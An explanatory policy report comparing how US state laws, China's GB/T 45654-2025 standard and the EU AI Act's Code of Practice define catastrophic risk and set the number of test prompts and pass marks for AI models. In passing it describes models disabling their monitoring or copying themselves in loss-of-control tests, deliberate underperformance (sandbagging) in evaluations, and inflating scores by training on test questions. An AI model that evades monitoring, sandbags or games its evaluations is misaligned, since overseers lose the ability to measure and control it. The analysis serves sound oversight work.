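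The list does not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A grader might still class instructions for a nerve agent under a broader entry, such as endangering national security or "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But a company could write questions for all 31 entries without asking for such instructions. Loss of control is harder to fit under an entry, because the list classifies what a model produces, and a model that disables its monitoring software may not write anything offensive.

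### From a legal category to a test question

To test a model for "catastrophic risk", a tester has to turn the legal category into prompts whose answers can be graded, and every step involves a choice. The following hypothetical example shows the steps for biological weapons under SB 53.

1. Harm. The statute supplies this part: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury in one incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon.

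2. Threat scenario. The developer decides who the attacker is, what resources the attacker has and how the model helps. It might choose one person with a biology degree, access to an ordinary laboratory and six months with the chatbot. It could instead choose a government weapons programme, whose specialists may need very different help.

3. Capability threshold. This is the level of ability at which the scenario becomes a serious concern. The developer might set it at the point where the model doubles the share of such people who can complete difficult laboratory work.

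4. Proxy task. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a safe task that needs similar skills. Volunteers might do laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or the model might answer written questions about why common experiments fail.

5. Test item. This is a single prompt with a marking rule. It might describe a routine experiment on a harmless bacterium that produced no result and ask for the likeliest cause. Biologists agree on the acceptable answers beforehand.

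The three state laws fix only the harm and leave the developer to choose the scenario, the threshold, the task and the test items.

A correct answer to the test item shows that the model can solve that laboratory problem. To conclude anything about weapons, the tester has to assume that the proxy task resembles the real work, that the difficulty of this work is what stops would-be attackers, and that the developer planned for the right kind of attacker. If the main obstacle is getting materials, the laboratory questions measure the wrong skill. A high score would then cause needless alarm, while a model with a low score could still help attackers by finding suppliers.

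Testing for loss of control needs a different kind of scenario, because the danger comes from the model itself. A tester might give the model a long assignment on a simulated company network where it could switch off its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. The test item is an entire environment, and the grader reads a log of what the model did.

Many of the Chinese categories take far fewer steps to test. If a tester asks a model for a job advertisement and the model writes one that excludes women, the discriminatory text is itself a harm listed in the standard. The grader can identify it from the reply alone, without an attacker, capability threshold or proxy task. This makes it much easier to write hundreds of short questions for the Chinese list than for the American definition.

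### Why no prompt can measure fifty deaths

Testers cannot measure the seemingly most precise part of the American definition, the figure of 50 people, because it describes an outcome in the world and they can observe only what the model does. A model's reply cannot show whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55, which might depend on the wind, the crowd or the nearest hospital.

Better tests would not solve this problem. Suppose 100 novices attempt a proxy task with a model's help and 30 succeed, while another 100 attempt it without the model and 15 succeed. This is good evidence that the model helps with the task. Suppose also that ten people a year try to make a biological weapon, and the task represents a step they all have to complete. At the trial's success rates, the model would help an extra 1.5 people a year complete that step.

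The number of deaths depends on what happens after that step. If one in ten of these people went on to kill more than 50, the model would add one such attack about every seven years. If it were one in 10,000, the model would add one about every 6,700 years. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, so running more prompts would not show which rate is closer to the truth. Estimating the rate requires evidence about attackers, materials, policing and medicine, and little of it exists for an event this rare.

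The statutes do not set a probability threshold either. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", but they don't specify whether one chance in a thousand per year is material. The FRONTIER Act is slightly more specific, defining acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A capability test helps estimate only the risk, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic.

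The casualty threshold focuses developers on mass-casualty scenarios rather than individual injuries, and after a disaster officials can count the victims to check whether it was met. But the exact number hardly matters for testing before release. New York lowered its figure from at least 100 people to more than 50, and it is hard to think of a test question that a developer would have had to change. The capability threshold, which the developer sets, affects the test far more.

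### Closed and open lists

The American definition of catastrophic risk is a closed list, so a harm that fits none of the entries does not count, however many people it kills. The EU's list is open because developers must also look for risks beyond the four it specifies. China's is partly open because it includes catch-all entries.

With a closed list, developers know what they have to assess, and their reports are easier to compare because they all cover the same categories. If the list were fully open, one developer might report on voter manipulation and another on emotional dependence on chatbots. A reader could not tell whether the first developer had found no problem with dependence or had not assessed it.

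Naming harms in the American laws gives developers limited guidance and makes their reports only somewhat easier to compare. A developer knows that it must consider biological weapons, but not which scenarios or tasks a regulator would accept. Each developer chooses its own, so two reports on biological weapons may describe tests with almost nothing in common, such as a multiple-choice quiz and a months-long laboratory trial with novices.

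The main argument for an open list is that legislators can't foresee every harm, and the history of the American definition gives it some support. CSIS says SB 53 was the first state bill to add loss of control, and the FRONTIER Act then added cyber weapons. Both additions came within two years of the veto of SB 1047. But neither risk was new, and researchers had discussed loss of control for many years. The additions are therefore better evidence that closed lists lag behind known risks than that the risks were unforeseeable.

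Such delays matter because changing a closed list usually takes a new law. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislation may also be needed to cover a new kind of harm. New York's regulator can recommend changes in its yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency can do so from 2029, but neither can add a harm to the definition. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which could reduce the number of companies covered. However, the bill gives the official no express power to extend the list of harms.

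Open lists can lead to inconsistent testing. A tester who has to write questions for "other commercial violations" must first decide what those are, and another tester may decide differently. A developer can also formally satisfy a duty to search for new risks by holding one short meeting and finding nothing. A written record of the risks it considered and rejected would make this harder, because an official could later ask why the developer dismissed a particular one.

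The EU's combination of four specified risks and a search for others seems better than either a closed or a fully open list. The specified risks give readers something to compare, and the search can cover harms that the drafters missed. However, developers have an incentive not to find a fifth risk, because they would then have to pay for another set of tests.

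## How does China's standard set the number of test questions?

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets numbers for safety testing that the American frontier laws leave out. A company that follows it writes at least 2,000 test questions and tests its model on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. The model passes if at least 90% of its replies contain none of the 31 listed risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, completed an English translation of the standard in May 2026.

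The standard applies to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a start-up that puts a small model behind a public chatbot needs the same 2,000 questions as Alibaba. The standard does not apply to a company that trains a frontier model but uses it only in its own laboratories.

### The question banks

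The State Administration for Market Regulation sets out the testing method in an appendix. A company first builds a bank of questions that might lead its model to produce harmful content. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which cover socialist core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks.

These quotas add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 = 850, plus 14 × 20 = 280). The bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company can choose which risks the remaining 870 cover.

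It also builds two smaller banks for refusal tests, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The minimum numbers are:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks |
| Harmful content, checked by technical means | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks |
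| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model must meet all of these marks. The minimum is 2,600 replies, and people must check 1,600 of them, made up of 1,000 for harmful content and 300 from each of the two refusal banks. This is not much work, since one person spending two minutes on each reply could grade them in about 53 hours. The technical check uses tools such as keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories).

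The two samples of 1,000 come from the same bank, and nothing requires them to differ. If a company draws both at random from a bank of 2,000, they will share about 500 questions, and about 500 others will appear in neither. The standard also doesn't require more than one run of each question, so a model that gives a harmful reply to a question one time in five will usually pass that question.

Each bank must "fully cover" every language that the service supports and every medium that it generates, but the standard sets no quota for either. If a service produces text and images in ten languages, there are twenty combinations, so a company that spreads a risk's 20 questions evenly would have one question for each. The company could also write nearly all of them in Chinese and argue that this still counts as full coverage. Read literally, the rule on media applies only to what the service produces,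 so a chatbot that accepts photographs but replies in text needs no questions that include photographs.

Companies must update their question banks at least once a month. The standard doesn't specify how many questions to replace, and it calls for a new safety assessment after important changes to the model, not after each change to the questions. A company's latest test result could therefore be based on an older version of the bank.

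### What the 90% pass mark lets through

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined, not to each one separately. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, or about 25 questions in a sample of 1,000. A model that gives harmful replies to all of these but passes every other question scores about 97.5%. If it failed every question on three such risks and passed the rest, it would still score about 92.5%.

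Risks with only 20 questions affect the score even less, because each contributes about ten questions to the sample. The group on violations of other people's rights consists of seven such risks. A model that failed every question in that group but passed all the others would score about 93%, which is enough to pass.

The 870 free questions make the pass mark even easier to reach. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 15% of the quota questions. It would score 85% on those alone and fail. If the company fills the rest of the bank with questions the model always handles well, the expected score rises to about 91.5%, above the pass mark.

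A larger bank can even reduce the number of questions a model is asked about a particular risk. If a company writes 10,000 questions, of which only 50 concern incitement to separatism, a sample of 1,000 will include about five of those 50. If it had written only the required 2,000, including the same 50, the sample would include about 25.

A separate pass mark for each risk would stop a model from failing an entire category unnoticed. It would also require a larger sample, because ten questions give little basis for a pass or fail decision.

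The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a good filter can't help a bad model pass. But the company writes the questions and the grading rules. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and it doesn't forbid reusing them in the assessment. A model trained on the test questions will probably do better on them than on new ones.

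### The two refusal tests

A model that refused every request would score 100% on harmful content, except perhaps in the specialised services where an unhelpful answer counts as a risk. It would also refuse every question it should refuse, so it would fail only on the second refusal bank, where it may refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions drawn.

That bank must include at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics. Nine concern China, including its political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. These are close to the topics a cautious company would want its model to avoid. Under the main text, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to produce illegal content, and answer all others.

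Like the 90% mark, these tests can let a model pass despite failing every question on a topic. A topic with 20 questions in a bank of 500 supplies about 12 of the 300 in the sample. A model could refuse all 12 questions about heroic martyrs, a refusal rate of 4%, and pass. A model could also answer all 12 questions about inciting the overthrow of the state, refuse the other 288, and pass with a refusal rate of 96%. A Chinese regulator would probably object to that, even though it meets the threshold.

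### A recommended standard that is hard to ignore

The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI rules, lists China's standard as one. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and samples, the 95% and 5% thresholds for refusals, and the list of 31 risks appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference". In principle, a company could therefore propose another way to show that 90% of its model's output is safe.

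In practice, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has little reason to try. The standard supports the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven government departments issued in July 2023 and which cover services offered to the public in China. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), a survey by a European standards project, describes the measures as China's first regulation specifically for generative AI. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a company can legally launch a model in China only after filing it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and meeting the regulator's standards.

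The recommended numbers get much of their force from the filing, because a company that cannot complete it cannot lawfully open its service. The standard itself contains no fines. SESEC (2025) counts 401 registered generative models as of June 2025, but all of them were registered before the standard took effect, so they don't show how officials apply the final text. Filings continued afterwards, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records that the CAC released the list for September and October 2025 on 11 November.

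### Who runs the tests

A company can run the tests itself. The standard's predecessor, the February 2024 technical document TC260-003, explicitly allowed a company to assess its own service or hire an outside agency, and required it to submit the report when it filed (CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). An in-house report needed signatures from the company's legal representative and from the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part. The 2025 standard drops these rules and is meant as a reference for companies, regulators and third-party evaluators.

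The authorities also ran their own tests, at least in 2024. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report that the CAC made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI undergo a mandatory review. Officials put batches of questions to the models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team came to the office and tested the model in the conference room. The company failed at first, and "the reason wasn't very clear", so its staff asked other companies what might have gone wrong. It passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

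*Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) and NBC Chicago describe the same review, and NBC Chicago adds that local CAC officials do the testing. Both rely on the Financial Times, so the only evidence is the account of one newspaper's unnamed sources. If their account is right, a company's own test is partly practice for the review. The company can meet every numerical requirement in the standard and still fail the review, because the questions are ones it has never seen and nobody has explained the grading rule to it.

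More recent reports suggest that the testing continued. Woo (2025) writes in the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that chatbots must pass an ideological test before they go public. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which draws on the Journal's reporting, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that prepare companies for the test.

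Press accounts sometimes misreport the numbers. TelecomLive describes a 2,000-question exam that models have to handle correctly, but 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank, and a model can pass with 100 harmful replies in a sample of 1,000. The Financial Times wrote that models should reject no more than 5% of questions, but that limit applies only to the bank of questions that a model should answer. A model that rejected only 5% of the questions in the bank it should refuse would fail by a wide margin.

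### What changed from the 2024 document

Before the national standard, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had already set the same numbers in TC260-003, with the same 2,000 questions, quotas for each risk, refusal banks and pass marks. CSET (2025) dates a draft of the national standard to May 2024 and the final version to April 2025. The committee published the final text two months later.

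Several things around the numbers did change.

TC260-003 called for a bank of 2,000 test questions, and its rules for the bank didn't mention languages or media. The 2025 standard requires the bank to cover all of a service's languages and media but keeps the total at 2,000. A service with many languages may therefore have only a few questions on each risk in each language.

TC260-003 required three samples of at least 1,000 questions each, one checked by hand, one by keyword and one with a classifier. The new version merges the keyword and classifier checks into one technical sample, so the minimum number of replies falls from 3,000 to 2,000. The change may matter less than it appears to, because a keyword check can miss a harmful reply that avoids the listed words and flag a harmless refusal that repeats them.

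TC260-003 said a company "should" have the 2,000 questions, and failing to meet a "should" provision did not affect the overall conclusion of the assessment. The 2025 version changes this to "shall" but puts it in the reference appendix, so the wording is firmer but its legal position is weaker. The list of 31 risks also moved to an appendix for reference, from a normative appendix, which forms part of the requirements.

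**Severe risks.** Under TC260-003, companies were to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard leaves this clause out. The clause set no number of questions or pass mark, so dropping it removed no testing requirement, but it was the passage closest to the American definition of catastrophic risk.

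TC260-003 also required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the authorities. The final standard omits this requirement.

### Sample questions and studies of Chinese models

A company can learn little from a risk's name about which questions to write. China Media Project examined a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard. A key body in the drafting process helped create the set. It gives Taiwan's democratisation as an example of undermining national unity. Other questions test whether a model identifies human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, or academic research and public art as possible forms of extremism. A company could easily write 50 questions on a risk without thinking of most of these examples.

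China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample set classes as a threat to national unity. Alibaba's model recommended some, but the Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's work instead. China Media Project asked only a few questions, in English, so the answers are only examples of how the models behave.

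The standard's listed drafting organisations also include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud. These companies know better than most officials what a model can do and what a test costs, but they also stood to benefit from a pass mark that their own models could reach.

One advantage of a fixed list is that outsiders can build tests from it. *CHiSafetyBench* and *JailBench*, two Chinese sets of test questions, are both based on earlier versions of the standard. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) follows the five groups and 31 risks and tests ten Chinese models. Its developers consider its automatic grader as good as human graders. *JailBench* (2025) expands the list to 40 types of risk.

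The minimum of 2,000 questions also looks low if replies are graded automatically. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a safety benchmark that a research academy under the industry ministry developed in early 2024. It has 400,000 Chinese prompts, 200 times the minimum. A classifier could grade that many replies, though most companies could not check them by hand.

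Scores depend heavily on who writes the questions. PC Gamer's *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators* reports Financial Times figures from a compliance benchmark by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. ByteDance's model scored 66.4%, Baidu's 31.9%, Alibaba's 23.9% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%. Baidu and Alibaba had already released chatbots to the public by then. The researchers may have chosen harder questions than the companies did, and without a common set of questions, a 90% pass mark does not set a consistent standard.

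Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. According to *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026), a summary of their work, the Chinese models refused or distorted far more of them than the Western models did. This may still be consistent with the standard's 5% limit on refusals, which applies only to questions that the company has agreed its model should answer. A company could have placed many of the political questions in the bank that its model should refuse.

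*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (September 2026) compares 13 openly available models on the safety of their replies to Chinese teenagers. It finds weaknesses in particular kinds of risk that a single overall score does not reveal, and even the leading models gave some replies that scored below zero. The study doesn't test compliance with the national standard, but it supports the worry, based on the arithmetic, that a single pass mark can hide such weaknesses.

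Some evidence suggests that Chinese regulation as a whole has made chatbots safer in ordinary ways. Woo cites researchers outside China who find that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. However, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Woo that users writing in English can more easily trick Chinese chatbots into giving dangerous information. Testing under the standard might not reveal this weakness, because the standard has no quota for English questions or for questions that use such tricks.

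Woo also reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The standard measures a model's output before any filtering, so one would expect the censorship to remain. The researchers may have used different versions from the ones that companies filed, or versions older than the standard. Companies may also rely on filters more than they are meant to under the standard.

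In its note on the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. This doubt seems most justified for duties that only the company can observe, such as updating the questions monthly. Officials can check a refusal rate by putting 300 questions to the model themselves, but to check the updates they would have to ask for old versions of the question bank.

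## What does the European Union require in place of a number?

The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models to a high scientific standard, but it doesn't set a number of prompts. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* makes developers of models with systemic risk evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, and a regulation of July 2026 sets out how the European Commission can test a model itself.

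Article 55 does not name a protocol, but it requires testing to be both "standardised" and "state of the art", which is hard to achieve. Testers take time to agree on a standard protocol, while the state of the art in AI testing can change within months. A developer can cite "standardised" to defend using a well-known set of biology questions, even if an official thinks those questions are no longer adequate for the newest models and cites "state of the art" in response.

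Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that developers must keep. For models with systemic risk, this includes detailed descriptions of any adversarial testing and of how the developer evaluated the model, with the criteria, metrics and results. The annex sets no minimum amount of testing.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

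### A code written for a handful of companies

Independent experts drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

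The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published some months earlier, contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. It refined the reporting duties instead.

The chairs of the drafting groups say in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. With so few, the AI Office can discuss test methods with each company separately and has less need for a fixed number that suits them all. But the chairs also cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years. Separate discussions will become much harder if the threshold stays where it is.

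### When a test is due

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it releases a model. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for judging the risks acceptable are no longer valid. This could happen after further training, a serious incident or a major improvement in test methods. The signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It is exempt if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe", as explained below.

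If a developer gives its chatbot a tool for running code, and this materially increases what the model can do in a cyberattack, the developer must finish a new assessment before it offers the tool to customers. It can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so it might repeat the cyberattack tests but keep the old results on chemical weapons.

Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout a model's development and use. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the quality requirements for full evaluations. The developer chooses what triggers them, for example each time it has used a certain amount of additional computing power for training.

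### What counts as a rigorous test

For full evaluations, the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The glossary in the European Commission's text gives examples of how to show this, including "large enough sample sizes" and measurements of statistical significance and power, which is the chance that a test will detect a problem of a given size if it exists. The developer must also guard against errors such as training the model on the test questions. The mention of sample sizes is the closest the Code comes to regulating the number of prompts. Because it is only an example, a developer could try to show accuracy in another way, but it is hard to see how ten prompts could give results as accurate as scientifically possible.

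External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. If testers measure hacking on a simulated network with no security staff, they should record that difference from real networks and consider how it affects the result.

Reproducibility means that another team can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer can show this by having outsiders repeat the test or by giving the AI Office what it needs to repeat it. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar idea.

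The methods must also be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice is the method that developers of these models generally accept as best. A company therefore can't defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a model fails easy questions about computer code even when testers try hard to get its best performance, an elaborate test of whether it can attack a power grid may be unnecessary.

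Signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed set of questions alone isn't enough. They must also test the model in the media relevant to each risk. The evaluation rules don't mention languages, so an AI Office official who wanted tests in Polish or Arabic would have to argue that external validity requires them.

### Elicitation and safeguards

Elicitation must also be at least state of the art and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms in a test (sandbagging). The Code suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools, improved prompts and additional training.

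How hard the testers must try depends on the attacker in the developer's risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that can retrain a model to remove its refusals, the testers must be able to do the same. A developer whose scenario includes only unskilled attackers can therefore justify a weaker test. The testers must also give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it.

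Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practice with the Code, notes that "pass@5" results have been reported in tests on weapons, meaning that a model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 67% of such tasks (1 − 0.8^5), compared with 20% if it had only one attempt at each. The higher figure is the better measure for an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a good answer.

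Developers must test safeguards separately. The more a developer relies on refusals or filters to argue that a model is safe, the more broadly and deeply it must test them, including by trying to get around them. Its report must compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison largely removes the ambiguity in Microsoft's framework about whether a model can't help with a weapon or merely refuses to.

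### Staff, time and access

The Code is unusually specific about who runs the tests. Each team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is testing for. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. These qualifications are only indicative, so a good tester without any of them could still qualify.

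Testers must get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also need relevant background information, such as earlier test results and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

The European Commission's text describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and test methods. This includes designing or adapting the tests, fixing faults in them, running them and analysing the results. The figure is an example of adequate time, not a strict minimum, so a developer could defend ten days for repeating an established test, and the AI Office could argue that a new laboratory study needs three months.

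The computing budget must allow for long and repeated runs. Testers also need engineers who can find software faults or stray refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. These requirements indirectly affect the number of prompts, because a team that can run each task only once can't measure how much the results vary.

### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers, so the Code goes beyond the Act's wording here. It also goes well beyond the three American state laws because it requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself.

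The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office. An evaluator needs significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. It must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code doesn't specify how much income from one developer makes an evaluator financially dependent. A laboratory that earns half its income from one developer looks dependent, but one that earns a tenth is much harder to judge. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report.

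Developers must give external evaluators the same kind of access, time and resources as internal teams. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without permission. This makes it harder for developers to train the model on those prompts so that it does better in the next evaluation.

There are two exceptions to the requirement for outside testing.

**A similarly safe model.** A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The developer must know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

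- the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- its scores on light benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is harder to defend for a new model whose reference model came out before the Code, because outsiders may not have tested either model.

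The number of questions in the benchmark also affects whether a model qualifies for the exemption. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on 100 questions and the new one scores 55%. The usual 95% margin of error on each score is about ten percentage points, so the developer could argue that the difference is due to chance. The AI Office could reply that a ten-point margin isn't "negligible", and that the Code requires a wide safety margin where measurements are uncertain. The AI Office's argument seems stronger, since otherwise a developer could qualify more easily by using a shorter test.

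**No qualified evaluator.** A developer can also release a model without an outside test if it looks for an evaluator early and can't appoint one. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must explain the failure in its report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify what fee or working conditions the developer must offer, so the AI Office may need to check whether the offer was serious.

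Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find a fault missed before release, although customers would already be using the model.

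### The model report and its five samples

A signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must include all the evaluation results needed to understand the systemic risks. It must also explain which tasks the testers used, how they scored them, how they elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans.

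The report to the AI Office must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code sets no other fixed number for test items, so an evaluation could consist of 50 prompts or 50,000.

Five samples can show an official what the test looked like and whether the questions were sensible and the grading plausible, but they reveal little about how often the model fails. If 3% of the model's replies are harmful, the chance that five random samples include a harmful one is about 14% (1 − 0.97^5). At a failure rate of 10%, the chance is about 41%. The AI Office would need more samples to check a reported rate, and it can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of them.

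Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for them.

### The developer sets the pass mark

Each signatory divides every specified risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The signatory decides which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, explains why, and adds a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

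For cyberattacks, a developer might define one tier as the ability to break into a poorly defended office network and a higher tier as the ability to break into a well-defended bank's network. If the model succeeds at the first task and fails at the second, the developer still has to judge how close it came. Given the safety margin, the developer should be cautious if, for example, the model completed nine of the ten steps needed to break into the bank's network.

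A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code is much stricter than the invented testing clause in the first section. But the signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. Its estimate of a risk can be as simple as "moderate".

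### Companies that have not signed

Developers must comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. The Act requires a developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Suppose a developer that hasn't signed the Code tests its model only with its own staff. Article 55 doesn't require outside testers, but the Commission could still find the testing inadequate, perhaps because the staff had two days and no version of the model without safeguards. The Code doesn't bind the developer, but officials will probably compare its testing with the Code, which describes what they accept from others. A non-signatory can therefore choose its methods more freely, but it can be less sure that the Commission will accept them.

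### The Commission's own tests

The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page with the Act's text as amended in July 2026, gives two grounds. The AI Office may check a developer's compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. Either way, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

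The first ground could soon become relevant. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office asked about independent external evaluations in its first formal requests for information, in August 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it for these tests, along with every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, so a developer couldn't obstruct a test of 50,000 prompts by letting through only a few an hour. It can also make the developer switch off logging where this is necessary to keep the test confidential, which would stop the developer from learning the prompts.

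The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members, according to Arab 48. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI model developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. These rules are more detailed than the Code's rules on evaluators that developers hire.

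In urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A bad test result would therefore also have to indicate a breach, such as a failure to reduce a known risk.

The regulation sets no number of prompts or pass mark for the Commission's own tests either. This lets the experts adapt a test to the model and stops developers from preparing for a known set of questions. But a developer that disagrees with the result can question the size of the Commission's sample, just as the AI Office can question the developer's.

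### What is settled and what is left to argue about

| Part of the duty | What the Code settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified staff and, with two exceptions, independent outsiders | When an evaluator is financially dependent |
| Which version, with what access | The most advanced and widely used versions, and those with few or no safeguards | What access is "adequate" |
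| Which harms | Four specified risks and a search for others | Whether the search was thorough |
| How widely | Relevant media, realistic attackers and expected uses | Languages and the number of scenarios |
| How many prompts | Large enough samples, as one sign of a valid test | The number |
| Pass mark | Measurable tiers with a safety margin | Where the tiers lie |
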